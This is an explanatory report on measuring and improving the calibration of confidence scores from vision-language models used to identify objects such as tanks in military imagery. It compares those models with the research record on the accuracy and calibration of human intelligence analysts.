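A model's record also depends on how common the thing sought is. Suppose software cuts a large image into tiles and an object detector marks those that seem to contain a missile launcher. It marks 95 percent of the tiles that hold one (the hit rate) and 1 percent of the tiles that don't (the false-alarm rate). If b is the base rate, the share of all tiles that hold a launcher, then

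P(launcher | detection) = 0.95 × b ÷ (0.95 × b + 0.01 × (1 − b))

If a detector marks 95 percent of tiles that hold a launcher and 1 percent of empty tiles, the share of its detections that are correct depends on how common launchers are. When one tile in 10 holds a launcher, 10,000 tiles include 1,000 with launchers. The detector marks 950 of those and 90 empty ones, so about 91 percent of its detections are correct. When one tile in 10,000 holds a launcher, a million tiles include 100 with launchers. The detector marks 95 of those and 9,999 empty ones, so about 0.9 percent of its detections are correct.

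The detector is the same in both searches. To be right 91 percent of the time in the second, it would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 110,000 instead of one in 100. Even at one in 100, it is a useful filter, because it reduces a million tiles to about 10,000 and keeps 95 of the 100 launchers. But an analyst who treats each detection as a probable launcher will be wrong almost every time.

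A score of 0.91 could therefore be well calibrated on a test set where launchers are common but wrong by a factor of 100 in a search of open country. An engineer who knows the new base rate can correct the score with the formula, provided the hit and false-alarm rates haven't changed. But an analyst searching for hidden launchers is usually still trying to find out the base rate.

### Getting a confidence figure from a vision-language model

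All these measures need a confidence score for each answer. The usual ways to get one from a vision-language model are to read its output probabilities, ask it to state its confidence, or compare its answers when the same question is repeated.

**Output probabilities.** The simplest internal confidence is the product used earlier for "T-" and "72," extended to the whole answer:

P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2) × … × P(last token)

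Multiplying token probabilities makes longer answers look less certain, even when each token is very likely. For example, ten tokens at 0.95 each give 0.60. Averaging the probabilities instead removes this effect and gives 0.95.

Users also need access to these probabilities, which some companies don't provide. Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, had to build substitutes for the probabilities of closed models. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) cites evidence that the probabilities also become less reliable after developers tune a model on human feedback.

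When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning can also distort the answer's token probabilities. If the model has already written three sentences arguing that the vehicle is a T-72, the token "72" is almost certain to follow, whatever the image shows. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested this explanation by masking the answer wherever it appeared in the reasoning and recomputing the probabilities. The final answers stayed the same, but the new probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better.

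**Asking the model.** Requesting a stated confidence works with nearly any model. A related method asks whether the answer is correct and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no":

confidence = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the confidence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This version again needs the output probabilities, so it mixes stated and internal confidence.

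*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that better prompts alone don't consistently stop models from overstating their confidence. Training can improve the calibration of stated confidence, but *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* reports that one training method lowered expected calibration error (ECE) without tying the model's stated confidence more closely to what it had perceived and reasoned in each case.

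**Agreement across samples.** Because the software picks tokens partly at random, the same question can produce different answers. The user asks K times and counts:

agreement = number of answers that match the most common one ÷ K

If six of ten answers are "T-72," three are "T-90" and one is "decoy," agreement is 0.6. "T-72" and "a T-72 main battle tank" must count as the same answer. A refinement called semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning, then measures how widely they spread across the groups.

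Welch and colleagues found that agreement across runs was generally more reliable than output probabilities when models reasoned in writing. Measuring agreement requires K runs instead of one, and it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. For example, a good decoy may lead the model to answer "T-72" in all ten runs.

### Temperature scaling

Once an evaluator has scored answers, the simplest repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling. Before a model produces probabilities, it gives each option a raw score z, which can be any number. The standard conversion raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power z and divides by the total for all the options. Temperature scaling first divides every raw score by one number, the temperature T:

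P(option) = e^(z/T) ÷ sum of e^(z/T) over all options

Suppose the raw scores are 4 for "T-72," 2 for "T-90" and 1 for "decoy." The probability of "T-72" is 84 percent at a temperature of 1 and 63 percent at a temperature of 2. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence and one below 1 raises it, but neither changes the top answer. The engineer picks the temperature that best fits a set of scored examples the model hasn't trained on.

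In one test by Guo and colleagues on photographs in 100 categories, this single number cut ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 percent. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, argues that 1.3 percent is too small to measure reliably with the data from that test. The drop from 16.5 percent is still far too large to be noise.

The method assumes that the scored examples and the images in use come from the same distribution. Ferdous shows that it can make calibration worse when they don't. On clean photographs of food, the small model was underconfident, stating about 0.9 while being right 99 percent of the time. The best temperature was therefore 0.5, which turns 0.9 into 0.99, and ECE fell from 0.090 to 0.002. On very dark versions of the photographs, accuracy fell to 22 percent while the model still stated about 0.87. The same temperature raised that confidence further, and ECE rose from 0.650 to 0.756.

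### Abstention curves

Instead of correcting the numbers, an operator can accept only answers above a cutoff and send the rest to a person. Two quantities describe the result:

coverage = accepted answers ÷ all answers

risk = wrong accepted answers ÷ accepted answers

With no cutoff, the 1,000 reports have 100 percent coverage and 30.5 percent risk. Accepting only reports with at least 75 percent confidence gives 80 percent coverage and 26.9 percent risk, and accepting only the 96 percent confidence group gives 50 percent coverage and 22 percent risk. Plotting risk against coverage for every cutoff gives an abstention curve, or risk-coverage curve. When a model discriminates well, risk falls steeply as coverage decreases. This curve is shallow, since rejecting half the reports lowers risk by only 8.5 percentage points.

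The curve doesn't require calibrated confidence scores, but a given cutoff must lead to the same risk in use as in testing. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested this with 300 questions about short videos. A cutoff of 0.71 reduced the error rate from 23.6 to 9.4 percent at 63.7 percent coverage. Ortiz then cut the number of video frames from up to 18 to six. The median stated confidence stayed at 0.9, which Ortiz takes as a sign that confidence doesn't track the amount of evidence.

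The cutoff nevertheless worked in that test. Coverage dropped to 53.7 percent, and the error rate among accepted answers stayed at 9.3 percent. Losing the frames had made the questions only slightly harder, so confidence didn't need to fall much. The dark photographs in Ferdous's test produced a clearer failure. Stated confidence averaged 0.87 even though 78 percent of the answers were wrong, so a cutoff of 0.71 would probably have let most of the errors through.

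### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers in place of a single one, and guarantees how often the set contains the truth. The engineer takes n scored examples and records, for each, 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. High values are cases in which the truth surprised the model. For a target coverage of 1 − α, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these values, where

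k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 examples and a 90 percent target, k is 90. If the 90th smallest value is 0.88, the set for a new image includes every label with a probability of at least 12 percent. If the model gives "T-72" 55 percent, "T-90" 30 percent, "decoy" 10 percent and "truck" 5 percent, the set contains T-72 and T-90.

The guarantee holds even for a poor model, although the sets will be larger. It requires only that the scored examples and the new cases be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and their order carries no information.

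"Coverage" here means the share of sets that contain the truth, and the guarantee applies to the average over all cases. The set in the example leaves out "decoy." If decoys were rare, the method could miss most of them and still reach 90 percent coverage overall. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual case without further assumptions. The basic method also needs a fixed list of labels, which a model writing free text doesn't have.

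Even average coverage can fall below its target when the images change. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, set thresholds for 90 percent coverage on ordinary photographs, then tested them on sketches of the same 1,000 kinds of object. Average coverage fell only to about 86 percent, but coverage was below 70 percent for 10 to 12 percent of the kinds and zero for the worst.

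A stricter target didn't solve the problem. With a target of 99.9 percent, one model's sets held an average of 453 of the 1,000 labels, but still contained the true label only 31 percent of the time for the worst class. Sharma and Dutta also couldn't predict from the photographs which classes would fail, so an engineer needs labeled examples from the new setting to find the weak ones.

### How many scored cases a test needs

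An evaluator with few scored cases can't tell a good record from an excellent one. For example, if a model labels a group of reports 97 percent, or "almost certain" under ICD 203, the evaluator can't determine whether the true success rate is 97 percent or only 90, which would be "very likely."

The chance of n right answers in a row is the success rate raised to the power n. For 20 reports, that chance is 54 percent (0.97²⁰) for the better model and 12 percent (0.90²⁰) for the worse one, so a perfect score on 20 vehicles doesn't rule out a 90 percent success rate.

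About 130 cases are enough for a reasonable test of a 97 percent label. The evaluator accepts the label if the model makes seven errors or fewer. A model that is right 90 percent of the time passes 4.6 percent of such tests, and one that is right 97 percent of the time fails 4.3 percent. Comparing two models on separate sets of images takes roughly 260 cases each to keep the test's error rates similar.

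These case counts are for one confidence level, so checking all seven ICD 203 bands requires many more cases. The evaluator also needs a separate set of cases for each condition that matters, such as haze or a new sensor. The cases must be independent. Fourteen vehicles in one hazy image share the same haze, so they count as far fewer than 14 independent cases.

Small samples also tend to inflate ECE, because chance alone creates gaps between confidence and accuracy. In a bin of 20 cases with perfectly calibrated 90 percent forecasts, the observed accuracy differs from 90 percent by about five points on average. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured one language model's ECE on random subsets of a 771-question test. The average fell from 0.263 with 50 questions to 0.240 with 500, and the standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008. The larger subsets shared most of their questions, so the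 0.008 figure understates the real uncertainty.

Wang calculates that when confidence scores can take any value, even a benchmark of about 14,000 questions can't resolve differences in calibration error smaller than about 0.028, though it can resolve differences in accuracy of 0.006. A model that used only a few fixed probabilities would be easier to check, because the evaluator could count the correct answers at each one.

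Wang also proves that without true labels, no analysis of a model's outputs can measure its calibration, because a calibrated model and an overconfident one can produce exactly the same numbers. Having a second model grade the first doesn't remove the need for true labels. Measuring calibration in the garrison example requires someone to find out what the vehicles were.

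## How well human analysts meet the standards

Intelligence agencies seldom score their analysts' judgments. Few analysts state numerical probabilities, and few offices later record what happened. One Canadian office recorded such probabilities, and its records are the best public evidence of how well calibrated working analysts are.

### Forecasts and quick judgments

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts put a number out of ten beside each forecast, such as "very unlikely [1/10]," but left these numbers out of the finished reports. Two outside experts later recorded the outcomes. Of 1,514 forecasts, 94 percent were on the correct side of 50 percent, and the AUROC was 0.94. The average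 Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always stating the base rate.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder and more important questions. Mandel and Barnes corrected it with a formula that pushes each probability f away from 50 percent:

corrected probability = f^a ÷ (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

For a yes-or-no forecast, this is the same as temperature scaling with a temperature of 1/a. The best fit was a = 2.2, which turns 75 percent into 92 percent. It cut the typical gap between stated probability and outcome from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes fitted and tested it on the same forecasts, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

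About a third of the office's unconditional forecasts went unscored, mostly because their wording was too vague to assign a number or to determine whether the event had happened. Counting every "could" and "might" as 50 percent raised the Brier score only to 0.097, so these exclusions did not produce the good result. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, translated verbal forecasts into numbers and again found good calibration with some underconfidence across 2,013 forecasts.

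Quick judgments look much worse. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) asked 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners to estimate the chance that statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Statements they rated at 90 percent were true 57 percent of the time. About two-thirds of the officials would have earned a better Brier score by answering 50 percent every time. Reading a two-minute warning about overconfidence improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274, still worse than the 0.250 for always answering 50 percent.

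Managers, and often colleagues, had reviewed the Canadian forecasts before they were counted. Mandel and Barnes suggest that having to defend a forecast to skeptical readers made the analysts cautious. Friedman's officials answered 30 to 40 questions in one survey, and Friedman treats the results as a measure of intuition. An analyst's first look at an urgent image is probably closer to the survey than to the reviewed report. The American records that Friedman summarizes are smaller, and their results are mixed. One set of 199 judgments on nuclear proliferation was overconfident at first but improved over time, and another set of 99 forecasts was poorly calibrated overall.

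Agencies therefore can't assume which way their analysts err. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that training analysts only against overconfidence may make them underconfident. Advice to hedge more would have improved the calibration of Friedman's officials, who were overconfident, but worsened that of the Canadian analysts, who were already underconfident.

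### Why naming an object is different

Imagery analysts mostly judge what something is, and the Canadian record doesn't cover such judgments. Mandel and Barnes left out explanatory judgments, such as the probable cause of a past event. These made up a quarter of the judgments in the reports and resemble identification more than forecasts do.

Identifying what an image shows and predicting what will happen go wrong for different reasons. In the airfield example in Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability*, the briefer judges whether the field is military and also predicts that the country will probably lengthen the runways. Nobody can know yet whether it will, because its leaders may not have decided. Whether the field is military is already a fact, and an analyst who gets it wrong has misread the evidence or fallen for a deception.

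Identifications are also harder to score, because analysts may never find out what a photographed vehicle was. Misses are even harder to score, because when nobody reports a tank, there is no stated probability to check.

The difference between present and future may matter less than these practical conditions. Friedman's officials were similarly overconfident about current facts and future events.

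### What image interpreters get right

Little is publicly known about how often today's military imagery analysts are right. *Benchmarking Human Performance for Visual Search of Aerial Images* (Rhodes, Cowley and colleagues, 2021) notes that error rates in the field "may be unclear." The most direct measurements come from US Army experiments in the 1960s, which mostly tested people at the end of interpretation school.

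*Human Factors Studies in Image Interpretation* (Martinek and Sadacca, 1961) introduces a set of these experiments. In one, John Ranes gave 109 new graduates photographs of a North Korean convoy with 14 identifiable vehicles and asked only for broad labels such as "truck" or "tank." In the first 15 minutes, the average graduate got 7.5 right and 6.5 wrong. Another 15 minutes added 0.9 right answers and 1.7 wrong ones, making the reports more complete but less accurate.

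The Army also tested calibration directly in *Impact of Feedback on Accuracy of Confidence Levels Assigned by Interpreters* (Thomas and Sadacca, 1967). Sixty trainees rated their confidence in each identification from 0 to 100, and were told that 80 percent of the identifications they rated 80 should be correct. They were generally overconfident, but underconfident about the identifications they rated lowest. Those who identified objects better also judged their own accuracy better. Showing trainees a summary of their past ratings and results made their later ratings somewhat better calibrated. Adding their marked answers and the photographs helped less than the summary alone, possibly because trainees then paid less attention to the summary.

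Doten, Cockrell and Sadacca (1966), in *The Use of Teams in Image Interpretation*, asked whether trainees' confidence could show which identifications needed a second look. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.41, just short of statistical significance, and trainees had almost no ability to tell whether they had found every target in a photograph. They also gave lower confidence ratings when the cutoff for sending identifications to a checker was lower, perhaps to get their work checked.

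The table gives the main accuracy results. The last row comes from Rhodes and colleagues, whose untrained online participants searched satellite images for everyday objects such as planes and tennis courts, usually for less than ten seconds an image.

| Study | People | Task | Share of reported objects that were right | Share of real objects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martinek and Sadacca | 109 new graduates | Name vehicles in a convoy | 50% | 60% |
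| Thomas and Sadacca | 60 trainees | Find and name military objects | 39% | 29% |
| Doten and colleagues | 32 trainees in pairs | Same, counting only what both accepted after discussion | 85–89% | 63–70% |
| Rhodes and colleagues | 417 untrained people | Find objects of the same type as a sample | 66% | 68% |

The photographs, targets and time limits differed too much to rank the groups from these rows. A model that names 60 percent of vehicles correctly might be better or worse than a trained person, depending on the images. The pilot studies may also slightly overstate how accurate people are. Martinek and Sadacca used historical records and experienced interpreters to establish what the photographs showed, and didn't score the few objects that these interpreters couldn't agree on.

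Agreement between two people was a better sign that an identification was correct than one person's confidence, but requiring agreement meant missing some targets. Identifications that both members of a pair accepted before any discussion were right 86 to 95 percent of the time, but the pairs found only 55 to 63 percent of the targets.

The wording of a request can also create errors. *Summary of BESRL Surveillance Research* (Birnbaum, Sadacca and colleagues, 1969) reports that interpreters told to "verify the presence of tanks" found numerous tanks where there were none, far more than interpreters who were simply asked to report what they saw.

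Newer experiments mostly concern civilian subjects. Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024), in *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, tested experts and non-experts on solar panels in aerial pictures. McGwire (1992), in *Analyst Variability in Labeling of Unsupervised Classifications*, had several analysts label the same satellite images of southern California. The analysts' accuracy differed significantly in most cases, and knowing the area better didn't predictably help. None of this work measures how well calibrated experienced military analysts are on current imagery, the comparison a buyer of a vision-language model would most want.

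### How readers understand probability words

Army interpreters in the 1960s normally marked identifications "positive," "probable" or "possible," and Birnbaum and colleagues found that these labels were only loosely related to accuracy. Even when a writer chooses the right word, the reader may take it to mean a different probability.

Sherman Kent discovered by accident that analysts could agree on a phrase while disagreeing about the odds it expressed. In March 1951 a National Intelligence Estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility." A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 percent. This startled the official, who had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence, and their answers ran from 20 to 80 percent, a range that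 covers "unlikely," "roughly even chance" and "likely" on today's ICD 203 scale.

A similar misunderstanding occurred in 1961. Military planners put the Bay of Pigs invasion's odds of success at around 30 percent, but their report said the plan had "a fair chance." The report's author expected readers to take this to mean "not too good," but President Kennedy took it as encouragement.

*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's CIA survey from Kent's time, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some of its synonyms but much disagreement on other terms. Kent's remedy was to publish a table of definitions, which could help only the readers who looked it up. His first version had 11 terms and drew finer distinctions than the evidence could support, so he cut it to five. Some colleagues liked the table, others laughed at it, and a few important ones never learned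 what it was for.

Numbers make an analyst's stated confidence clearer, but they don't make the judgment any better. Thomas and Sadacca's trainees used a numerical scale that Army researchers had introduced partly because the old verbal terms were ambiguous, and they were still overconfident. Friedman collected a random subset of answers in terms recommended for US intelligence, such as "likely" and "almost certain," and found the same bias as with percentages.

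Writing both the term and the odds, as in "likely (55–80 percent)," would have prevented the official from misunderstanding Kent. It also keeps the standard term and doesn't suggest that the analyst can tell 67 percent from 68. But readers still can't tell from it whether the writer's "likely" judgments come true 55 to 80 percent of the time.

### Tests of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Analysts have a well-known method for meeting the standard on alternatives. In Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA, the analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. The analyst marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis, then favors the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. For the garrison, fresh track marks would count against a decoy but would fit a T-72 and a T-90 equally well,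 so they wouldn't help choose between those two.

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is meant to counter confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for a favored answer. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, compared analysts who had just trained in ACH with untrained colleagues from the same cohort. The ACH group was better at judging how useful each piece of information was. However, its probabilities were marginally less accurate and less coherent, meaning they more often broke basic rules such as adding up to 100 percent. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined how the 50 analysts in that experiment had used the evidence, so the two papers are not independent tests.

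Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) leaves out base rates, which is a weakness. Suppose nine in ten tanks at similar garrisons are T-72s and the rest are T-90s, and a hazy image fits both equally well. The ACH table shows a tie, but the chance of a T-72 is still 90 percent. The hypotheses in the analysts' experiment also had unequal starting odds, which put ACH at a disadvantage. Imagery analysts often face unequal odds too, since some vehicles are much more common than others.

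The experiment used tidy numerical evidence, so its result might not apply to real sources, which are often unreliable. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) tested this with 227 participants and evidence that varied in reliability and credibility. The ACH group's probabilities were no more coherent than those of people who used no set technique.

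Analysts may also have had little confirmation bias for Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to remove. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, whose second study tested Dutch military analysts, describes earlier experiments in which UK analysts showed little of this bias. Some of them seemed to weigh evidence in a more sophisticated way than ACH prescribes.

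The best defense of ACH is that it is also meant to leave a record. A supervisor can see from the table that the analyst considered a decoy, what evidence counted against it, and which entry to change if a new image arrives. Tests of accuracy and coherence don't measure that benefit. It is a good reason to keep the table, but not to trust the resulting probabilities more. Someone would still have to test whether supervisors catch more mistakes with the table than without it.

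### Following the standards and being right

ICD 203 requires accurate judgments, but most of its detailed rules concern how analysts express and support them. None of the experiments above compared analysts who followed the directive with analysts who didn't on the same questions, so they can't show whether following it improves accuracy. The Canadian analysts used mostly clear wording and forecast well, but the study had no comparison group. The officials Friedman studied were badly overconfident even though they used approved terms.

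A fluent model could likewise learn to write "likely," state its confidence in a separate sentence and list two alternatives without getting better at telling a T-72 from a T-90. Evaluators would need to score its identifications separately from how it reports them, preferably against those of experienced analysts who had the same images, background information and time.

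## Benchmark tests of confidence in vision-language models

Researchers have mostly tested models' confidence on general images, such as textbook diagrams, geometry problems and photographs of food. These images come with known answers, so evaluators can score thousands of cases, but a good score doesn't show that a model can identify a vehicle in a hazy image of a garrison. In these tests, most models' stated confidence was far higher than their accuracy.

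### Stated confidence by model and task

Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Overconfidence is Key*, asked GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision for their confidence on difficult scenes. Both were badly calibrated, but the test used only 39 images. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, ran a much broader test in which ten models reasoned step by step, answered, and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 percent.

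The ten models were of three types. Developers train instruction-tuned models, such as GPT-4.1, mainly to follow requests. Text reasoning models, such as o1, get extra training in working through a problem in writing. Visual reasoning models, here OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, also use the image while doing so. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for six of the ten models.

| Model | Type | College-level questions (MMMU-Pro) | Facts from images (Visual SimpleQA) | Math (MathVista) | Math (MathVision) |
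|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | visual reasoning | 0.047 | 0.085 | 0.242 | 0.111 |
| o4-mini | visual reasoning | 0.174 | 0.069 | 0.388 | 0.327 |
| o1 | text reasoning | 0.245 | 0.145 | 0.474 | 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | instruction-tuned | 0.321 | 0.275 | 0.485 | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | instruction-tuned | 0.392 | 0.371 | 0.466 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | instruction-tuned | 0.496 | 0.252 | 0.418 | 0.660 |

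The other four models, all open, had calibration errors between 0.31 and 0.62 on these tasks. All ten models answered between 43 and 50 percent of MathVista questions correctly, so greater accuracy can't explain why o3's calibration error there was about half that of most others.

Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so these figures can also be used to estimate roughly how confident the models were. GPT-4.1 got 65 percent of the MMMU-Pro questions right and 43 percent of the MathVision ones. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, as most of the models seem to have been, its average stated confidence was about 97 percent on both. In ICD 203 terms, that would be "almost certain," while its accuracy on MathVision corresponds to "unlikely." The average confidence of o3 must have been between 69 and 78 percent on MMMU-Pro and between 45 and 67 percent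 on MathVision, so it did fall on the harder questions.

It isn't clear why o3 did so well. Both visual reasoning models came from OpenAI, which has not published how it trained them, so reasoning with images may or may not be the cause.

Xuan and colleagues also gave the models the same problems as images and as text, for example a function as a graph or as an equation. In mathematics, the ECE of Qwen2.5-VL 72B was 0.353 with images and 0.008 with text. Part of this gap arose because the models answered many more of the text versions correctly, which lowers the ECE of a model that always states high confidence. For o3, the ECE was 0.088 with images and 0.075 with text. When the researchers put the question inside the image, both accuracy and calibration got worse, even for o3 and o4-mini.

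Better prompting slightly improved both calibration and accuracy. The researchers first had the model describe the image and rate its confidence in the description, then had it answer the question given that rating. For Qwen2.5-VL 72B, this cut ECE across all the two-form problems from 0.431 to 0.365 and raised accuracy from 53.7 to 57.0 percent. An ECE of 0.365 is still far too large to take the model's stated confidence at face value.

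### Internal confidence on damaged photographs

Real images are often lower in quality than test images. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, De Jong and Valdenegro-Toro added noise, blur and compression to pictures and showed them to three commercial models. Calibration error rose as image quality fell, and the models stayed overconfident throughout. The companies didn't provide token probabilities, so the researchers couldn't check whether the models' internal confidence was better calibrated.

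Ferdous could make that comparison, using two small open models with about 2 billion parameters each (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model answered four-option questions about the same 100 food photographs, both clean and with six kinds of damage, each at three strengths, for 3,800 answers in all. One of them, Qwen2-VL, is the small model whose stated confidence hardly fell on very dark photographs. Its confidence also stayed near 0.9 under every other kind of damage.

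Several conditions produced only one error or none, which is too few to judge a confidence score. The next table shows Qwen2-VL's discrimination, measured by AUROC, in five conditions with more errors.

| Damage | Errors in about 100 answers | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Heavy loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
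| Moderate darkness | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe darkness | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

In the first three rows, the margins of error for the two scores don't overlap, so internal confidence was almost certainly the better guide to which answers were wrong. It lost that advantage in severe darkness, where average internal confidence fell by only about 6 percentage points although most answers were wrong. Ferdous therefore recommends checking image quality before giving the image to the model.

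The second model, SmolVLM, gave a confidence number in only one of five trial requests. Its internal confidence also helped to find errors, but less reliably than Qwen2-VL's, and it too was close to chance in severe darkness.

A larger comparison was less favorable to internal confidence. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. On A-OKVQA, a set of 1,145 questions that require general knowledge as well as the picture, stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.70, depending on the model. Four internal measures based on token probabilities scored between 0.51 and 0.64, and clearly beat stated confidence for only one model. On OKVQA, a similar set, they clearly beat stated confidence for at least two of four models.

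The question format may explain some of the disagreement. Ferdous's models chose among four foods, while Ta and colleagues' models answered in their own words, which spreads probability over several phrasings of the same answer. Free-text descriptions of military imagery are closer to the second case, so the result from the food photographs is weak support for using token probabilities to measure confidence in them.

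### Repeating the question with altered images

Ta and colleagues found a way to expose some errors that a model makes on every try. In their example, a model kept calling a bag a "pouch." When they added faint random noise to the picture, its answers varied among "pouch," "bag" and "pocket."

Their method, visual semantic entropy, makes ten slightly noisy copies of the image, gets one answer for each, and groups the answers by meaning. It then calculates

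uncertainty = sum over all pairs of different groups of (share of answers in the first) × (share in the second) × (distance in meaning)

with each pair counted in both orders. Suppose six answers are "T-72," three are "T-90" and one is "decoy." Let the distance between the two tanks be 0.3 and the distance from either tank to a decoy be 0.9. The uncertainty is 2 × (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 0.27. If three answers were "decoy" and one were "T-90," it would rise to 0.41, although six answers in ten would still be "T-72." The result isn't a probability, but it reflects that mistaking a decoy for a tank is a bigger error than confusing two tanks.

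On A-OKVQA, visual semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.80, compared with 0.62 to 0.78 for ordinary semantic entropy, which repeats the question without changing the image. Visual semantic entropy scored lower on VILP, a set of 900 questions with many pictures that contradict what the wording suggests. Its AUROC there was 0.65 with Qwen2.5-VL and 0.67 with Gemma 3, compared with 0.54 and 0.66 for the ordinary method.

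Ta and colleagues also tested whether the method responds to ambiguity in the relevant part of the image. Adding noise only to the objects mentioned in the question or answer gave an AUROC of 0.79, and adding it everywhere except those objects gave 0.75. The small difference suggests that much of the method's success comes from how unstable the model's answers are in general. The method is still useful for finding errors, but it wouldn't show an analyst that the turret was the unclear part.

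Some other methods also reword the question between tries. Ta and colleagues found that rewording changed the answers more than image noise did, so disagreement between answers under those methods may reflect the prompt more than the image.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can also train a model to state better numbers. The most thorough attempt on images is by Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, who had models state one confidence for what they perceived and another for their reasoning. The two combine into an overall figure through the harmonic mean:

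overall confidence = 2 × visual × reasoning ÷ (visual + reasoning)

A model with a visual confidence of 0.3 and a reasoning confidence of 0.9 gets an overall confidence of 0.45, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.6. The formula suits cases like the hazy garrison, where flawless reasoning about a vehicle that is hard to see shouldn't produce much confidence.

The training rewarded each right answer and subtracted the Brier score of the overall confidence. Training the visual score was harder, because nobody had labeled which of the model's image descriptions were correct. In place of labels, Xiao and colleagues covered 80 percent of the image at random and measured how much the probabilities of the words in the description changed. If the probabilities barely changed, the model probably wasn't relying on the image. The researchers also took into account how spread out the model's token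 probabilities were.

This measure could be used on its own to detect descriptions with no basis in the image. Xiao and colleagues compared it with another model's grades of 1,500 captions, and it distinguished correct captions from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.746. The visual score is trained to match this measure, so trust in the score should be limited by the measure's errors and by the fact that a second model, not people, checked it.

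After training on 12,000 questions, the average ECE of Qwen3-VL 4B over 13 benchmarks fell from 0.421 to 0.098, and its AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Accuracy also rose, from 52 to 73 percent, which alone would have reduced the overconfidence. A fairer comparison is with an earlier training method that reached 70 percent accuracy and an ECE of 0.167. Splitting the confidence into two numbers by itself left the ECE almost unchanged at 0.164, so the gain came from how Xiao and colleagues trained the model.

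When questions were asked without the image, the untrained model's average stated confidence was still 0.70, compared with 0.93 when the image was included. The trained model's average fell from 0.83 to 0.22. This improvement has practical value because an automated system could easily send a model a blank or corrupted file.

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* tested whether the trained models' confidence depended on what they wrote before stating it. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the model's description of the image with a different one and recomputed the probability of each confidence score. The scores hardly changed in about 40 percent of comparisons with the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, and in 82 to 90 percent after training with VL-Calibration.

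The next table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model, averaged over ten benchmarks, with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. For the last row, the researchers inserted a single error into a correct description, argument or answer.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.402 | 0.081 |
| AUROC | 0.561 | 0.768 |
| Average drop in confidence when software hides the model's own written work | 0.079 | −0.018 |
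| Average drop in confidence when the written work contains a planted error | 0.084 | 0.065 |

The negative figure means hiding the written work slightly raised confidence. Planted errors in the image description had less effect than planted errors in the final answer. After training, 57 percent of the models' written answers contained an expression of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me recheck," but confidence did not consistently drop after one.

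These results are consistent with the missing-image test. In the planted-error experiments the real image was still there, and the model could have based its confidence on the picture and the question without using its own description of them. The AUROC of 0.77 shows that the confidence score helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But an analyst couldn't use the written description to explain the score, or assume that an error in the description would have lowered it.

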